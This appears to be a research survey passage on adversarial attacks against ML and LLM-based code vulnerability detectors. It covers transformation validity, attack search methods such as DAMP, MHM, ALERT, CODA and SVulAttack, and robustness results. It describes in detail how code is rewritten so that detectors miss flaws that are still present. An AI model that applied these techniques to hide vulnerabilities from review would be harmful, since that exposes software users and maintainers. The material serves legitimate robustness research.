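In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) tried to reuse other researchers' published transformations. They found 94 in 28 publications. Nineteen came with code, and from these they chose four that worked on C or C++ and offered several transformations, including the study by Risse and Böhme. The four supplied 39 transformations suitable for functions from the Devign dataset.

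Hort and colleagues implemented all 39 transformations and examined up to 20 transformed functions for each by hand. They found that 23 changed the program's behaviour, and kept the other 16.

One faulty transformation moved the declaration of a loop counter into the first of two `for` loops, which left the counter out of scope in the second loop, where it was also used. A compiler would catch this mistake if the original function could be compiled. In another case, a variable-renaming tool did not handle functions that contain assembly code, where the same variables can appear in a different syntax.

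The result makes it hard to accept a transformation as semantics-preserving just because a publication describes it that way. It doesn't mean that 59% of transformed functions are broken, since one bad function was enough to exclude a transformation. It also doesn't show that the original studies had errors at this rate, because some of the tools were built for other purposes, such as disguising a program's author, and for other kinds of code.

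The 16 remaining transformations may also contain errors. A transformation that breaks one function in ten would pass a check of 20 randomly chosen functions with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Hort and colleagues acknowledge that more extensive checks might find further faults, and suggest a shared library of transformations with proofs of correctness.

Their original aim was to improve detectors by combining predictions for a function and its variants. They used two older fine-tuned models, VulBERTa and PLBART. The 16 transformations changed 49% of the predictions, about equally in each direction, and combining the predictions did not help. VulBERTa alone was 64.71% accurate, but a majority vote over its predictions for the variants was 51.43% accurate, with ties counted as "safe". The best accuracy from any combination was 62.52%, achieved by averaging the two models' outputs for the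 original function without using the variants.

### Undefined behaviour and the label

The last row of the table is correct, even though `n > 15` is the fix for the overflow in `save_tag`. The two versions differ only for a text of 16 characters, where the original overflows its buffer and C leaves the behaviour undefined. They are therefore equivalent wherever the original has defined behaviour. A prover that uses this notion of equivalence would accept the fix as a preserving edit, although it removes the vulnerability.

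One remedy is to treat memory errors as observable behaviour, so that the function obs from the definition of equivalence records an out-of-bounds write just as it records a returned value. Developers can detect these errors by building the program with a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which checks memory accesses and reports violations. Replaying a 16-character text would then distinguish the two versions of `save_tag`, even if the stray write had no visible effect.

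Reordering declarations may change whether an attacker can exploit the flaw in `save_tag`, even though the mistake in the source code stays the same. As the reordering example showed, the order can affect what the stray byte overwrites. The byte does no harm in unused space, but if it overwrites part of a pointer, it may crash the program or do something worse.

"Still vulnerable" can mean that the code contains the same mistake or that an attacker can still exploit it. A test of whether detectors recognise the mistake needs only the first, weaker condition. An attacker who wants to exploit the transformed program has to check the second, using the compiler and settings that produce the released version.

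Checking labels by hand is slow. Li and colleagues marked the vulnerable lines in each original program so they could trace them in the transformed version, then had experts examine 200 randomly chosen vulnerable programs. All 200 were still vulnerable, but the work took about 105 hours, roughly half an hour per program. Their dataset has 50,562 vulnerable functions, including the transformed versions.

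Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, also relied on manual review. They studied CodeQL, a conventional analyser that uses hand-written rules to follow untrusted data to dangerous operations. A language model rewrote JavaScript functions to try to silence CodeQL's alert while keeping the flaw. Passing a project's tests could not confirm that the flaw remained, because those tests check functionality without exercising the flaw. One author therefore reviewed all 514 rewrites, and a second rechecked every rewrite that had silenced an alert and a random 10% of the others.

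Some of the rewrites used a module that the file did not import, so CodeQL might have raised no alert only because the code was broken. Cao and colleagues added the missing import and ran CodeQL again. They counted a rewrite only if the completed program was still vulnerable and CodeQL still raised no alert.

A faulty edit may also introduce a flaw into safe code, for instance by leaving a variable without a value. If a detector then correctly changes its verdict from "safe" to "vulnerable", a study that still uses the old label would count the change as a false alarm.

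### Correcting the success rate for invalid edits

Suppose that a detector correctly flags 100 vulnerable functions and an attack changes 80 of those verdicts to "safe". The reported attack success rate is 80%. On inspection, three quarters of the 80 successful variants turn out to be valid, while the rest don't compile, behave differently or no longer contain the flaw. That leaves 60 real evasions, and the realizable success rate is

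0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, or 60%.

Multiplying the 80% success rate by the 75% validity rate works only if the 75% describes the successful variants. If it instead describes all 100 variants, 25 are invalid, and how many real evasions remain depends on which ones. If all 25 are among the 80 successes, 55 real evasions remain. If 20 of them are the variants that failed to fool the detector, 75 remain. With only an overall validity rate, realizable success could therefore be anywhere from 55% to 75%. Broken code may well be more likely than working code to confuse a model.

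The 90.9% that Sun and colleagues report is an overall rate of this kind. They count variants that don't compile as failed attacks, which is the right approach. But this check only works for functions that compile before the attack, and for the full set of 5,000 they relied on the parser.

### Naturalness

An edit can be valid and still look odd enough for a reviewer to reject it. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a program's operational semantics, which is what it does when it runs, from its natural semantics, which is what its names and style convey to a human reader. In one example, a short function checks whether a buffer is empty. An earlier attack renamed the variable `buffer` after an unrelated command handler, while the paper's own attack, ALERT, renamed it `queue`. Both versions run exactly as before. The paper cites research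 on the Eclipse and Mozilla projects, where reviewers rejected 21.7% of patches for bad names or broken coding conventions.

The most direct way to measure naturalness is to ask people. Yang and colleagues had participants rate variants from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (very natural). Variants with ALERT's names averaged 3.95, while those from the earlier attack, which picked names at random, averaged 2.18.

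Ratings are too slow to guide a search, so ALERT uses a model to suggest names that fit the surrounding code and keeps those closest in meaning to the original. It measures closeness by the cosine similarity between their vectors *u* and *v*,

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The vectors come from the same pre-trained model that the attacked detector was built on, so this is partly a measure of what that model finds similar. A fitting name can also mislead. A developer who sees `queue` may expect items to leave in the order in which they arrived, and nothing in the function says so.

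Zhu and colleagues consider a transformation natural if it comes from developers' commits, though a common pattern can still produce awkward code when applied in the wrong place. Cao and colleagues call a rewrite natural if it uses conventional programming constructs and has a plausible maintenance reason. One of their rewrites builds a shell command by joining array items instead of concatenating strings. The change looks like routine tidying, but it produces the same command, so an attacker can still inject commands.

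Naturalness matters more when people or style checkers review the code. Sun and colleagues describe many of their optimised names as unnatural and say that style checkers or a project's naming rules might catch them. Their success rates don't account for such screening, so they apply better to a fully automated pipeline than to a project with human reviewers.

Naturalness is also weak evidence that an edit is valid. Adding a missing length check is a very natural edit, but it removes the flaw.

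Every rewrite in the main experiment by Cao and colleagues met their criteria for naturalness, but they applied the criteria themselves, knowing whether each rewrite had suppressed the alert. They acknowledge that this shows only that the model made the kind of change they had asked for. Testing whether a maintainer would merge such a change would require reviewers who don't know which changes are attacks.

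## How attacks choose which transformations to apply

An attacker can edit most functions in thousands of valid ways, and it is rarely obvious which edits will change a detector's verdict. Evasion is therefore a search problem. Let *f* be the detector, *c* a program with true label *y*, and *T* a fixed set of semantics-preserving transformations. The attacker applies up to *k* of them in order and solves

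maximise *L*(*f*(*t*ₘ(… *t*₂(*t*₁(*c*)) …)), *y*), over *t*₁, …, *t*ₘ in *T*, with *m* ≤ *k*.

The loss *L* grows as the detector's output moves away from the true label. For a vulnerable function it is usually −log *p*(vulnerable), so maximising it means minimising the estimated probability that the function is vulnerable. Researchers call an attacker who can choose any such sequence of transformations a *k*-adversary, and they also use this idea to train models on damaging sequences.

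The limit *k* applies to the number of edits, regardless of their size, so renaming one variable and moving half a function into a helper each count as one edit.

Even a small *k* leaves a lot to search. The 14 transformations in the catalogue by Mahmud and colleagues give

14 + 14² + 14³ = 2,954

sequences of up to three. That is before the attacker decides where to apply them. If each transformation fitted ten places in a program, there would be 140 choices at each step and about 2.8 million sequences. (Some of these produce the same program, because the order of two unrelated edits often doesn't matter.)

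Renaming gives far more options. The example function `save_tag` has five names an attacker could change: `src`, `n`, `buf`, `i` and `sum`. With 5,000 candidates for each, there are about 3 × 10¹⁸ possible renamings (5,000⁵). Testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 100 million years.

An attacker can't reliably choose edits by testing each one separately and combining the best, because edits interact. Suppose a detector gives `save_tag` a 0.70 probability of being vulnerable. Renaming `buf` alone raises this to 0.74, and renaming `sum` alone raises it to 0.72, but renaming both lowers it to 0.41, below the usual threshold of 0.5. A search that keeps only edits that lower the probability would reject each renaming and stop at 0.70. This is a local optimum, where no single edit improves the result but a combination of edits does.

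### Random edits as a lower bound

The simplest attacker picks edits at random and needs no access to the model. Mahmud and colleagues did this with coding agents, where each test is a long and expensive run. Random edits give a lower bound on the possible damage, because a directed search over the same edits could find any that the random attacker found. If random edits hide 20 of 100 vulnerabilities, the best possible choice of edits hides at least 20, and perhaps all 100.

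The bound holds only if the edits caused the damage. An agent's results vary from run to run, so an experimenter who tried many random variants and reported only the worst run would mistake some of this variation for an effect of the edits.

The gap between the random and best results depends on the model. Yefet and colleagues compared random names with names chosen by their own attack, DAMP, allowing both the same number of trials. Their main target was code2vec, an early network that predicts a Java method's name. Random names changed 65.9% of its correct predictions, and DAMP changed 94%. The difference was much larger for a graph network that predicts which variable belongs in a blank in C# code, where random changes to a name's characters succeeded 3.8% of the time and DAMP 42%. Testing with random edits alone might have made the graph network seem nearly immune. Both models are now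 outdated, and neither was designed to detect vulnerabilities.

### Following the gradient

DAMP requires white-box access. In code2vec, the attacker can write a variable's name as a one-hot vector, which has one position for each name in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the current name and 0 everywhere else. Training uses gradients to adjust a model's weights. DAMP holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to this vector instead. To push the model towards a chosen wrong label *y*′, it computes

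*v*′ = *v* − *η* ∇ᵥ*L*(*f*(*c*), *y*′),

where *v* is the one-hot vector and *η* is the step size. The result is no longer one-hot, so DAMP takes the name at its largest entry. If any wrong label will do, it moves in the direction that increases the loss for the correct label.

One gradient calculation therefore gives an estimate for every name in the vocabulary. The estimate can be wrong because it assumes the loss changes linearly between two names that may be far apart. DAMP checks each promising name by renaming the variable and running the model, then repeats the calculation from there. It can follow several candidates at once. Yefet and colleagues say the search takes a few seconds at most.

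The method works less well on other models and other edits. DAMP's vocabulary has an entry for each whole name or, for the graph networks, each character. Yang and colleagues point out that this doesn't fit CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two pre-trained code models whose tokenisers split names into pieces. Swapping two statements has no gradient, because there is nothing halfway between the two orders.

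Yefet and colleagues also tested a baseline that doesn't use the model and instead picks the name that occurs most disproportionately under the target label in the training data. For renaming attacks on code2vec, this baseline beat DAMP on four of ten target labels, which suggests that code2vec had learned strong links between certain names and certain labels. In untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as a success, the baseline did worse than random names.

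### Searching with confidence scores

Many black-box attacks assume that the model returns a probability along with its predicted label. The attacker can then tell whether an edit helped even when the label stays the same.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, use these probabilities to guide a random walk. At each step, their attack, MHM, picks a variable and a new name at random. If *p* is the model's confidence in the correct label before the renaming and *p*′ its confidence afterwards, MHM accepts the new name with probability

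min(1, (1 − *p*′) / (1 − *p*)).

MHM always accepts a step that lowers the model's confidence, and sometimes accepts one that raises it. In the `save_tag` example, renaming `buf` raises the confidence from 0.70 to 0.74, so MHM accepts the step with probability 0.26/0.30, or about 87%. If it then tries renaming `sum`, the confidence falls to 0.41, so it accepts that step too. MHM can therefore escape a local optimum, but it uses many queries to test names without evidence that they will work.

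Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on models that identify which of 104 programming problems a C or C++ program solves. It changed 71.3% of a recurrent network's correct predictions and 92.1% of those made by ASTNN, a network that uses syntax trees. ASTNN was more accurate before the attack (98.2% against 92.9%), so high accuracy did not protect it. An attack designed for ordinary text changed 92.5% of the recurrent network's predictions, but only 11.1% of the attack's outputs were valid programs, so its success rate was 10.3%.

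ALERT, the attack by Yang and colleagues in which a pre-trained model suggests natural-looking names, uses its queries more selectively. It first ranks the variables by importance. For each variable, it replaces each occurrence of the name, one at a time, with an "unknown" marker, records how far the victim's confidence in the correct label falls, and adds up the falls. In `save_tag`, `i` occurs seven times, and `buf` and `sum` three times each, so ranking these three local variables would take 13 queries before the attacker tried any new names.

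ALERT starts with a greedy search. It takes the most important variable, tries each suggested name and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence the most, then moves to the next variable. If the model's prediction doesn't change, ALERT starts a genetic search, which treats a list of replacements as one candidate solution. Each initial candidate renames one variable. The search creates new candidates by joining parts of two lists or making a random substitution, and keeps those that reduce confidence the most. In the `save_tag` example, joining the two single renamings would immediately produce the successful pair.

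On vulnerability detection, ALERT's genetic stage raised the success rate by only four to five percentage points and nearly tripled the number of queries. Compared with a version of MHM that chose from ALERT's list of names, the greedy stage alone used 82.57% fewer queries, while the full attack used 49.62% fewer.

When MHM used ALERT's list of names, it scored only slightly lower than ALERT in the naturalness ratings described earlier, so the list probably affected the ratings more than the search did. Four programmers each rated variants of 100 short C functions without knowing which attack had produced them. The panel was small and saw only functions on which all the attacks had succeeded. The paper also reports the original MHM's average inconsistently, as 2.18 in the introduction and 1.86 in the results.

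### Borrowing from programs with another label

*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) introduces CODA, an attack that uses programs the model already places in a different class to narrow the search before it starts. Even with a sensible list of names, the earlier attacks could get stuck in local optima, and they made many calls to the model.

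CODA starts with the model's second most likely label for the target program, which for a vulnerability detector is the other label. CODA takes training examples that the model correctly assigns that label, replaces all names with a placeholder, and keeps the examples that most resemble the target. It then edits the target to look more like these examples without changing its behaviour.

CODA changes the target's structure first. If the target is `save_tag` and 30 of the 40 loops in the selected safe functions are `while` loops, CODA converts the target's `for` loop to a `while` loop with a probability of 75%. It treats branches, arithmetic shorthand and constants in the same way. It generates several versions and keeps the one most similar to the safe functions. It then renames variables using names from those functions, starting with the names closest in meaning, and checks after each renaming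 whether the model's prediction has changed.

The table gives the share of correct predictions that each of five attacks changed on the Devign vulnerability dataset. CARROT, an earlier attack, renames variables and inserts dead code, guided by gradients and changes in the model's predictions. The first and third rows come from Yang and colleagues, and the others from Tian and colleagues.

| Attack | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
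|---|---|---|---|
| MHM, using ALERT's names | 35.66% | 55.17% | – |
| CARROT | 33.72% | 37.40% | 84.32% |
| ALERT, greedy stage only | 49.42% | 71.98% | – |
| ALERT, both stages | 53.62% | 76.95% | 82.69% |
| CODA | 89.58% | 94.72% | 98.87% |

These results are historical, and the detectors were only about 64% accurate before any attack. The results also count prediction changes in both directions, so 89.58% isn't the share of vulnerabilities that CODA hid. Tian and colleagues describe their results as averages over ten runs, but they may have copied ALERT's figures for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT from the earlier paper, since those figures are identical in both papers to two decimal places.

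CODA's advantage is still large, and across five tasks on CodeBERT it made 78.58% fewer queries than ALERT and 65.73% fewer than CARROT. Like the earlier result from counting names, its success suggests that much of what these models had learned lies in the style of each class. Its main drawback is that the attacker needs the training data or something close to it. That data is easy to get for a detector trained on Devign, but much harder to get for a commercial language model.

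CODA, the best attack in the comparison, also missed some programs that weaker attacks succeeded on. Across all tasks and models, 7.48% of the programs were vulnerable only to CARROT and 2.88% only to ALERT. CODA's results therefore give only a lower bound on how many programs were vulnerable.

### Combining names and structure

CODA makes all its structural edits before it starts renaming, so it can't switch to a different loop that would work better with the new names. *HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) alternates between the two kinds of edit.

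HogVul chooses names with particle swarm optimisation, a method in which many candidate solutions share information as they move through the search space. Each candidate, or particle, is a version of the program with its own set of renamings. In outline, its next move is

*w* · (its previous move) + *c*₁ · (the step towards its own best version) + *c*₂ · (the step towards the swarm's best version),

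where *w*, *c*₁ and *c*₂ set the weight of each part. Names have no natural direction, so "moving towards" a version means becoming more likely to adopt its replacements. Early in the search the weights favour wide exploration, and later they make the swarm converge.

HogVul's second search changes the program's structure. It counts the loops, branches and other constructs in the program, chooses among them with extra weight on control flow, and hides parts of the code to find where a change would most reduce the model's confidence. The two searches share the best program found so far. If one search makes no progress for a fixed number of rounds, HogVul switches to the other and continues from the shared program.

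This requires confidence scores, and the attacker has to evaluate many candidates in each round. Yang, He and colleagues tested their attack on Devign, DiverseVul, BigVul and D2A, and report an average improvement of 26.05% in attack success rate over two earlier attacks, ALERT and DIP (which inserts dead code). Removing either kind of edit lowered the success rate, which supports combining them. However, the victim models were again CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, which date from 2020 and 2021, so the results provide little evidence about newer detectors.

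### When the model returns only a label

A code review service may return "vulnerable" or "safe" with no probability. The search then gets almost no guidance, since an edit that lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.55 produces the same answer as one that leaves it unchanged.

If the model's answers vary, the attacker can estimate the probability by repeating the question. If it answers "vulnerable" 17 times out of 20, the estimate is 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.08. Even after 20 queries, that is too imprecise to show whether a renaming lowered the probability by 0.03. This method doesn't work if the model always gives the same answer.

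SVulAttack, which Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) present in *Shield broken*, instead uses similarity to estimate the model's confidence and the importance of each statement. It then uses these estimates in a greedy or genetic search for a combination of transformations. The genetic version succeeded in 49.0% of attacks on LineVul, an openly available vulnerability detector. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a 150.0% improvement over DIP and a 240.3% improvement over CODA, which implies success rates of about 19.6% and 14.4% for those attacks. They also attacked general language models, including GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4. The main risk of relying on such estimates is that they may be wrong for a particular model, and the attacker may then waste queries on statements that don't affect its prediction.

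An attacker can also search for transformations that fool a substitute model and then try them on the target, an approach called transfer. The substitute can be an existing model with open weights, or one that the attacker trains to imitate the target on labels obtained by querying it. Yefet and colleagues mention imitation as a way to use gradient attacks without the target's weights. But in their tests they found no significant evidence that DAMP's edits transferred between models trained on the same dataset, and the edits generally didn't work on other programs either. Transfer fails when the substitute and the target have different weaknesses, and the attacker may not discover this until the real attempt.

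### Success rates depend on the number of attempts

Attackers care about queries because services charge for them, limit them and may treat a burst of near-identical submissions as suspicious. Researchers have to care too, since almost any search succeeds more often if it runs for longer. If each query had an independent 2% chance of changing a verdict, the success rate after *Q* queries would be

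1 − 0.98^*Q*,

which is 18% after 10 queries and 87% after 100. Real queries aren't independent, and some functions may resist every edit, but the example shows how a larger budget can make one attack look much stronger than another.

Published limits on an attack's search use different units. Yang and colleagues stopped MHM after 100 iterations because over 95% of the successes in a small trial had occurred by then, but each iteration makes many queries. The comparison between DAMP and random names is easier to interpret because both had the same number of trials. In a transfer attack, the attacker may query the target only once, after hours of computation on the substitute model.

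Yang, He and colleagues use one measure that divides success by the number of queries. This helps, but it can favour an attack that stops early. Suppose one attack hides 30 of 100 vulnerabilities with 10 queries each, and another hides 60 with 100 queries each. The first gains 3 percentage points per query and the second 0.6, but someone who can make 100 queries may prefer the second. Reporting the success rate at several fixed query limits would show both how efficiently each attack uses its queries and how many vulnerabilities it can hide.

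Trying more attack types can also raise the reported success rate. *ALIBI* (2026), a study of attacks through code comments, includes only vulnerabilities that the detector found before the attack. It counts a success if any of ten attack types changes the verdict from "vulnerable" to "benign" within five refinements. If each type hid 10% of the vulnerabilities independently, the combined rate would be 65%, so comparing *ALIBI*'s success rate with that of a single attack would be misleading.

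The victim model and dataset can affect an attack's success rate more than its budget does. CODA changed 89.58% of CodeBERT's correct predictions on Devign, but the results in Jiang and colleagues' comparison imply that it succeeded about 14% of the time against LineVul.

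## Measured robustness of trained vulnerability detectors and code classifiers

*NatGVD* tested graph-based detectors with rewrites that change the graph. Many of the attacks described so far rename variables instead, which leaves the links in a control-flow or data-flow graph unchanged and might make these detectors seem safer than ones that read tokens.

### An attack on graph-based detectors

In the example function `save_tag`, the attack could turn `sum += src[i]` into `sum = sum + src[i]`, the check `n > 16` into `16 < n`, and the `for` loop into a `while` loop. It can also break a long calculation into steps with temporary variables, negate a condition and swap its branches, or split a condition containing "and" or "or" into several `if` statements. It adds no dead code, because the researchers assume that reviewers or analysis tools would find it.

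The attacker sees only the detector's label and has no confidence scores to guide a search, so the attack generates many variants of each function. It starts with one edit per variant, then combines pairs of rules or applies one rule in several places. In the test on UniXcoder, 178 vulnerable functions produced 28,828 variants, or about 162 per function. The attack succeeds on a function if the detector misses any of that function's variants.

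The table gives the evasion rates. Devign, ReVeal and ReGVD are graph networks. The other two models are transformers: UniXcoder, which was pre-trained with syntax trees, and LineVul, which takes plain tokens as input.

| Rewrite | Devign | ReVeal | ReGVD | UniXcoder | LineVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `+=` written out in full | 3.18% | 41.67% | 5.71% | 5.41% | 0% |
| `for` to `while` | 17.45% | 37.29% | 6.48% | 0% | 0% |
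| Condition negated, branches swapped | 16.56% | 49.15% | 29.91% | 8.19% | 1.62% |
| Sides of a condition swapped | 1.88% | 46.63% | 4.96% | 2.70% | 0% |
| Any single edit | 17.73% | 39.34% | 27.71% | 7.30% | 1.81% |
| All variants | 33.33% | 53.04% | 36.02% | 13.48% | 2.07% |

The study defines the evasion rate as the share of true positives that the attack turns into false negatives, but its edits could be applied to only 30.8% to 62.82% of true positives, depending on the model. UniXcoder's rates of 7.30% and 13.48% match 13 and 24 of the 178 transformed functions, so the rates probably exclude functions that no edit could be applied to. If the same holds for ReVeal, the attack hid at most a third of all the vulnerabilities ReVeal had detected (0.5304 × 0.6282 = 0.33). A separate denominator for each rewrite would also explain why one rewrite can have a higher rate than "any single edit".

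Making more edits did not always help the attacker. Negating one condition hid 49.15% of functions from ReVeal, but negating several hid 37.06%. This may be partly because the single-edit version lets the attacker try each suitable place separately.

The researchers suggest that models that don't use graphs may be more robust. But they tested all three graph networks on the Devign dataset and both transformers on BigVul, so the difference could come from the datasets. LineVul's 2.07% also depends on the edits they used. The genetic search by Jiang and colleagues, described earlier, succeeded in 49.0% of its attacks on LineVul.

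All the variants made from Devign functions compiled. Two of the researchers also compared 100 transformed files with the originals and found no change in behaviour. Hort and colleagues found faults in 23 of 39 published transformations, so a check of only 100 files across every type of edit is useful but fairly limited.

The researchers showed ten people, mostly doctoral and other students, a short example of each rewrite. All ten found the rewrites natural, though four said they wouldn't themselves split conditions or turn a `while` loop into a `for` loop. The participants did not review whole transformed functions, which on average had roughly twice as many lines as the originals and more than twice the cyclomatic complexity, a measure based on the number of independent paths through the code. A reviewer might accept a small rewrite such as `16 < n` but still question a function that had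 doubled in length.

### Why a graph does not give invariance

Write *φ*(*c*) for the input that a model receives after its software has processed code *c*. If a rewrite *t* satisfies

*φ*(*t*(*c*)) = *φ*(*c*),

then every model that reads *φ*(*c*) gives the same output before and after the rewrite. Removing all names from the input, for example, guarantees invariance to renaming.

Devign and ReVeal don't have this guarantee, since their nodes carry vectors computed from the text of the code. Their graphs also include syntax, so `sum += src[i]` and `sum = sum + src[i]` have different nodes, even though a compiler will usually produce the same instructions for both. The first statement has a single operator, while the second has an assignment, an addition and a second mention of `sum`.

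A graph network spreads this difference. In simplified form, each round updates the vector *h* of a node *v* from its neighbours *N*(*v*):

*h*ᵥ′ = *U*(*h*ᵥ, Σ *M*(*h*ᵤ)), summed over *u* in *N*(*v*),

where *U* and *M* are functions that the network learns. A new node affects its neighbours in the first round and their neighbours in the next. The final prediction combines the vectors from the whole function, so a small edit can change it.

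A better graph could remove some of these differences, but no graph can remove them all and keep everything that matters. If one could, comparing graphs would be enough to decide whether any two programs are equivalent, which no algorithm can do. Designers therefore have to choose which differences to discard, and they can discard too much. Without constants, for instance, the graph of `save_tag` would be the same whether the check was `n > 16` or `n > 15`, so it could not show the fix.

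Devign and ReVeal use similar graphs, but swapping the sides of a condition made Devign miss 1.88% of functions and ReVeal miss 46.63%, so the graph doesn't fully explain the difference in robustness. Each of the eight kinds of single edit made ReVeal miss between 28% and 50% of functions. Many of ReVeal's probabilities seem to lie close to its threshold, which would explain this pattern better than sensitivity to one structure, but the study doesn't report the probabilities needed to confirm this.

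### Edits to token-based detectors

Risse and Böhme tested six transformers on the Devign dataset. Adding white space, removing comments, or renaming a function or its parameters changed accuracy by about one percentage point or less. Reordering the parameters lowered it by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the model. Adding a function and a call to it reduced accuracy by 1.8 to 18.1 points, and pasting code from the training set into a comment reduced it by 2.1 to 11.5.

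Renaming can affect token-based detectors much more than Risse and Böhme's results suggest. On the same dataset, ALERT changed more than half of CodeBERT's correct predictions and more than three quarters of GraphCodeBERT's by renaming variables, and both models are among Risse and Böhme's six. ALERT searches for damaging names, whereas Risse and Böhme used random ones and renamed only functions and parameters.

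The two studies also measure different things. If a renaming changes 10% of predictions from right to wrong and 9% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only one point although 19% of predictions have changed. A small fall in accuracy under random edits is therefore poor evidence that a detector can withstand an attacker.

### Two Python detectors

The evidence discussed so far concerns C and C++. *Adversarial Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Python Source Code Vulnerability Detectors*, by Farasat, Bouzid and Posegga, tested two Python models, VUDENC and an earlier detector by Farasat and Posegga. Both look for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser.

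The researchers selected 42 vulnerable samples with typical signs of these attacks, such as script tags. They renamed variables related to the flaw, split telltale strings into pieces, rewrote some text as character codes, changed the form of some conditions, and added unused variables and calculations.

VUDENC's reported accuracy fell from 97.8% to 59.5%, and the other model's from 98.8% to 40.4%. These comparisons are misleading because the original figures appear to come from the models' earlier tests, which included safe code. All 42 altered samples are vulnerable, so accuracy on them is the same as recall. VUDENC found 25 of them and the other model found 17. The models' published recall was 80.8% and 91.3% respectively, which would correspond to about 34 and 38 of the 42.

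Even that comparison assumes that the 42 samples were as easy to classify as the original test set. The second model lost about 21 detections, which is too many to attribute to chance, but VUDENC's loss of about nine is less certain. The study doesn't report clean recall on the 42 samples, the effect of each edit alone, or any check that the altered programs still worked. Still, removing familiar strings and names is a sensible way to test whether a detector depends on them.

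### Features that go with the label

These failures probably occur because the models learn features that correlate with vulnerability in the training data but don't cause it. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Suppose that half of the functions in a dataset are vulnerable, and that 70% of the vulnerable functions but only 30% of the safe ones copy data into a fixed buffer. A rule that flags every function with such a copy would be right 70% of the time, even though it doesn't test whether the function checks the data's length first.

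A vulnerability detector can reduce its training errors by relying on surface features that correlate with flaws, such as a name like `buf`, a project's coding style or a familiar kind of loop. These are much easier to learn than the length check that determines whether a buffer can overflow. That check may take up only a few tokens, and its meaning depends on the buffer's size and the rest of the function. Semantics-preserving edits often change the surface features, so a prediction based on them can change even though the flaw is still there.

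*Are We Learning the Right Features?* (Das, Fabiha and colleagues, 2025) proposes evaluating detectors by separating the features that contribute to a vulnerability from those that only correlate with it. A simple way to do this is to compare a vulnerable function with its patch, which keeps most of the function's names and style but removes the cause of the flaw. In the example above, the copying rule gives both versions the same answer, so it is right about one of them and its accuracy falls from 70% to 50%.

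### Vulnerable functions and their patches

Risse and Böhme's dataset, VulnPatchPairs, allows this comparison. They built it from the Devign dataset, which records the commit that fixed each vulnerable function in two projects, the video library FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. Risse and Böhme used those records to retrieve the fixed versions, which gave them 13,100 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions.

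As mentioned earlier, their six models averaged only 43.4% accuracy on the pairs. The best, VulBERTa, reached 52.7%, and the worst, CodeBERT, 29.4%. Shortcuts that a patch leaves untouched would give 50%, so they can't fully explain the result. If *a* is the share of pairs in which both verdicts are right and *d* the share in which both are wrong, then

accuracy = ½ + (*a* − *d*)/2,

because every other pair has one right verdict and one wrong one. An accuracy of 43.4% means that *d* exceeds *a* by 13.2 percentage points. In other words, the models were more likely to call the vulnerable version safe and the patched version vulnerable than to get both right.

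Something in the patches must therefore make these models more likely to classify code as vulnerable than the original flaws do. Perhaps patches tend to add checks, and functions with many checks are more common among the vulnerable training examples. The study doesn't test this.

The false-positive rate points the same way. It averaged 13.1% on the safe functions in the standard test set and 64.9% on the patched functions. (These rates and the accuracies can't all describe the same trained models, since a false-positive rate of 64.9% and the reported recall of 75.4% would give 55% accuracy on the pairs. The likeliest explanation is that each figure is the best value from ten rounds of training.)

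Training on pairs of flawed and patched code helped the six models a little on unseen pairs, where they then averaged 59.8%. This training was of limited use elsewhere, as the models averaged only 55.9% on the standard test set, compared with 65.7% after ordinary training.

Wrong labels can't explain the low accuracy. In Risse and Böhme's check of 100 functions labelled vulnerable, 23 had no vulnerability and 9 were undecided. If a supposedly vulnerable function is actually safe, so is its "patched" version, and a perfect detector would correctly call both safe but get credit for only one. If this affects a share *q* of the pairs, a perfect detector scores

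1 − *q*/2.

That gives 84% even if all nine undecided functions are safe. It still gives 62% under the stricter standard by which Ding and colleagues accepted only 24% of Devign's labels. Label errors make the exact scores uncertain, but scores well above 43.4% are still possible.

A stronger objection is that whether a function is vulnerable can depend on what its callers pass to it. If every caller of `save_tag` limits the text to ten characters, the faulty check does no harm. Neither a model nor a human reader can determine this from the function alone, so part of the models' failure may come from missing context.

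### Fine-tuned language models

Risse and Böhme studied small, old models. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, asked whether more recent language models have the same problem after training for this task. They used five open models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, which are still small by current standards at 6.7 to 8 billion parameters.

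Huang and colleagues built two datasets from the same vulnerable functions. One pairs them with their patched versions, and the other with unrelated safe functions. They trained each model on each dataset, once with labels only and once with an explanation for every label. GPT-5.4 wrote the explanations, with access to the correct label and the developer's commit message.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is recall minus the false-positive rate. A detector that flagged functions at random would score zero, however many it flagged.

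| Safe code in training | Explanations | Safe code in test | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | No | Unrelated | 84.97% | 23.67% | 61.3 |
| Unrelated | No | Patched | 96.98% | 94.38% | 2.6 |
| Unrelated | Yes | Unrelated | 67.23% | 30.16% | 37.1 |
| Unrelated | Yes | Patched | 69.41% | 64.60% | 4.8 |
| Patched | No | Patched | 77.65% | 67.62% | 10.0 |
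| Patched | Yes | Patched | 59.84% | 53.95% | 5.9 |

When trained on unrelated code with labels only, the model separated vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones fairly well but flagged nearly every patched function as vulnerable. The other four models did the same, with false-positive rates above 94%. Their F1 scores of about 72% to 73% on the patched test are misleading, because a detector that always answered "vulnerable" would score about 72%.

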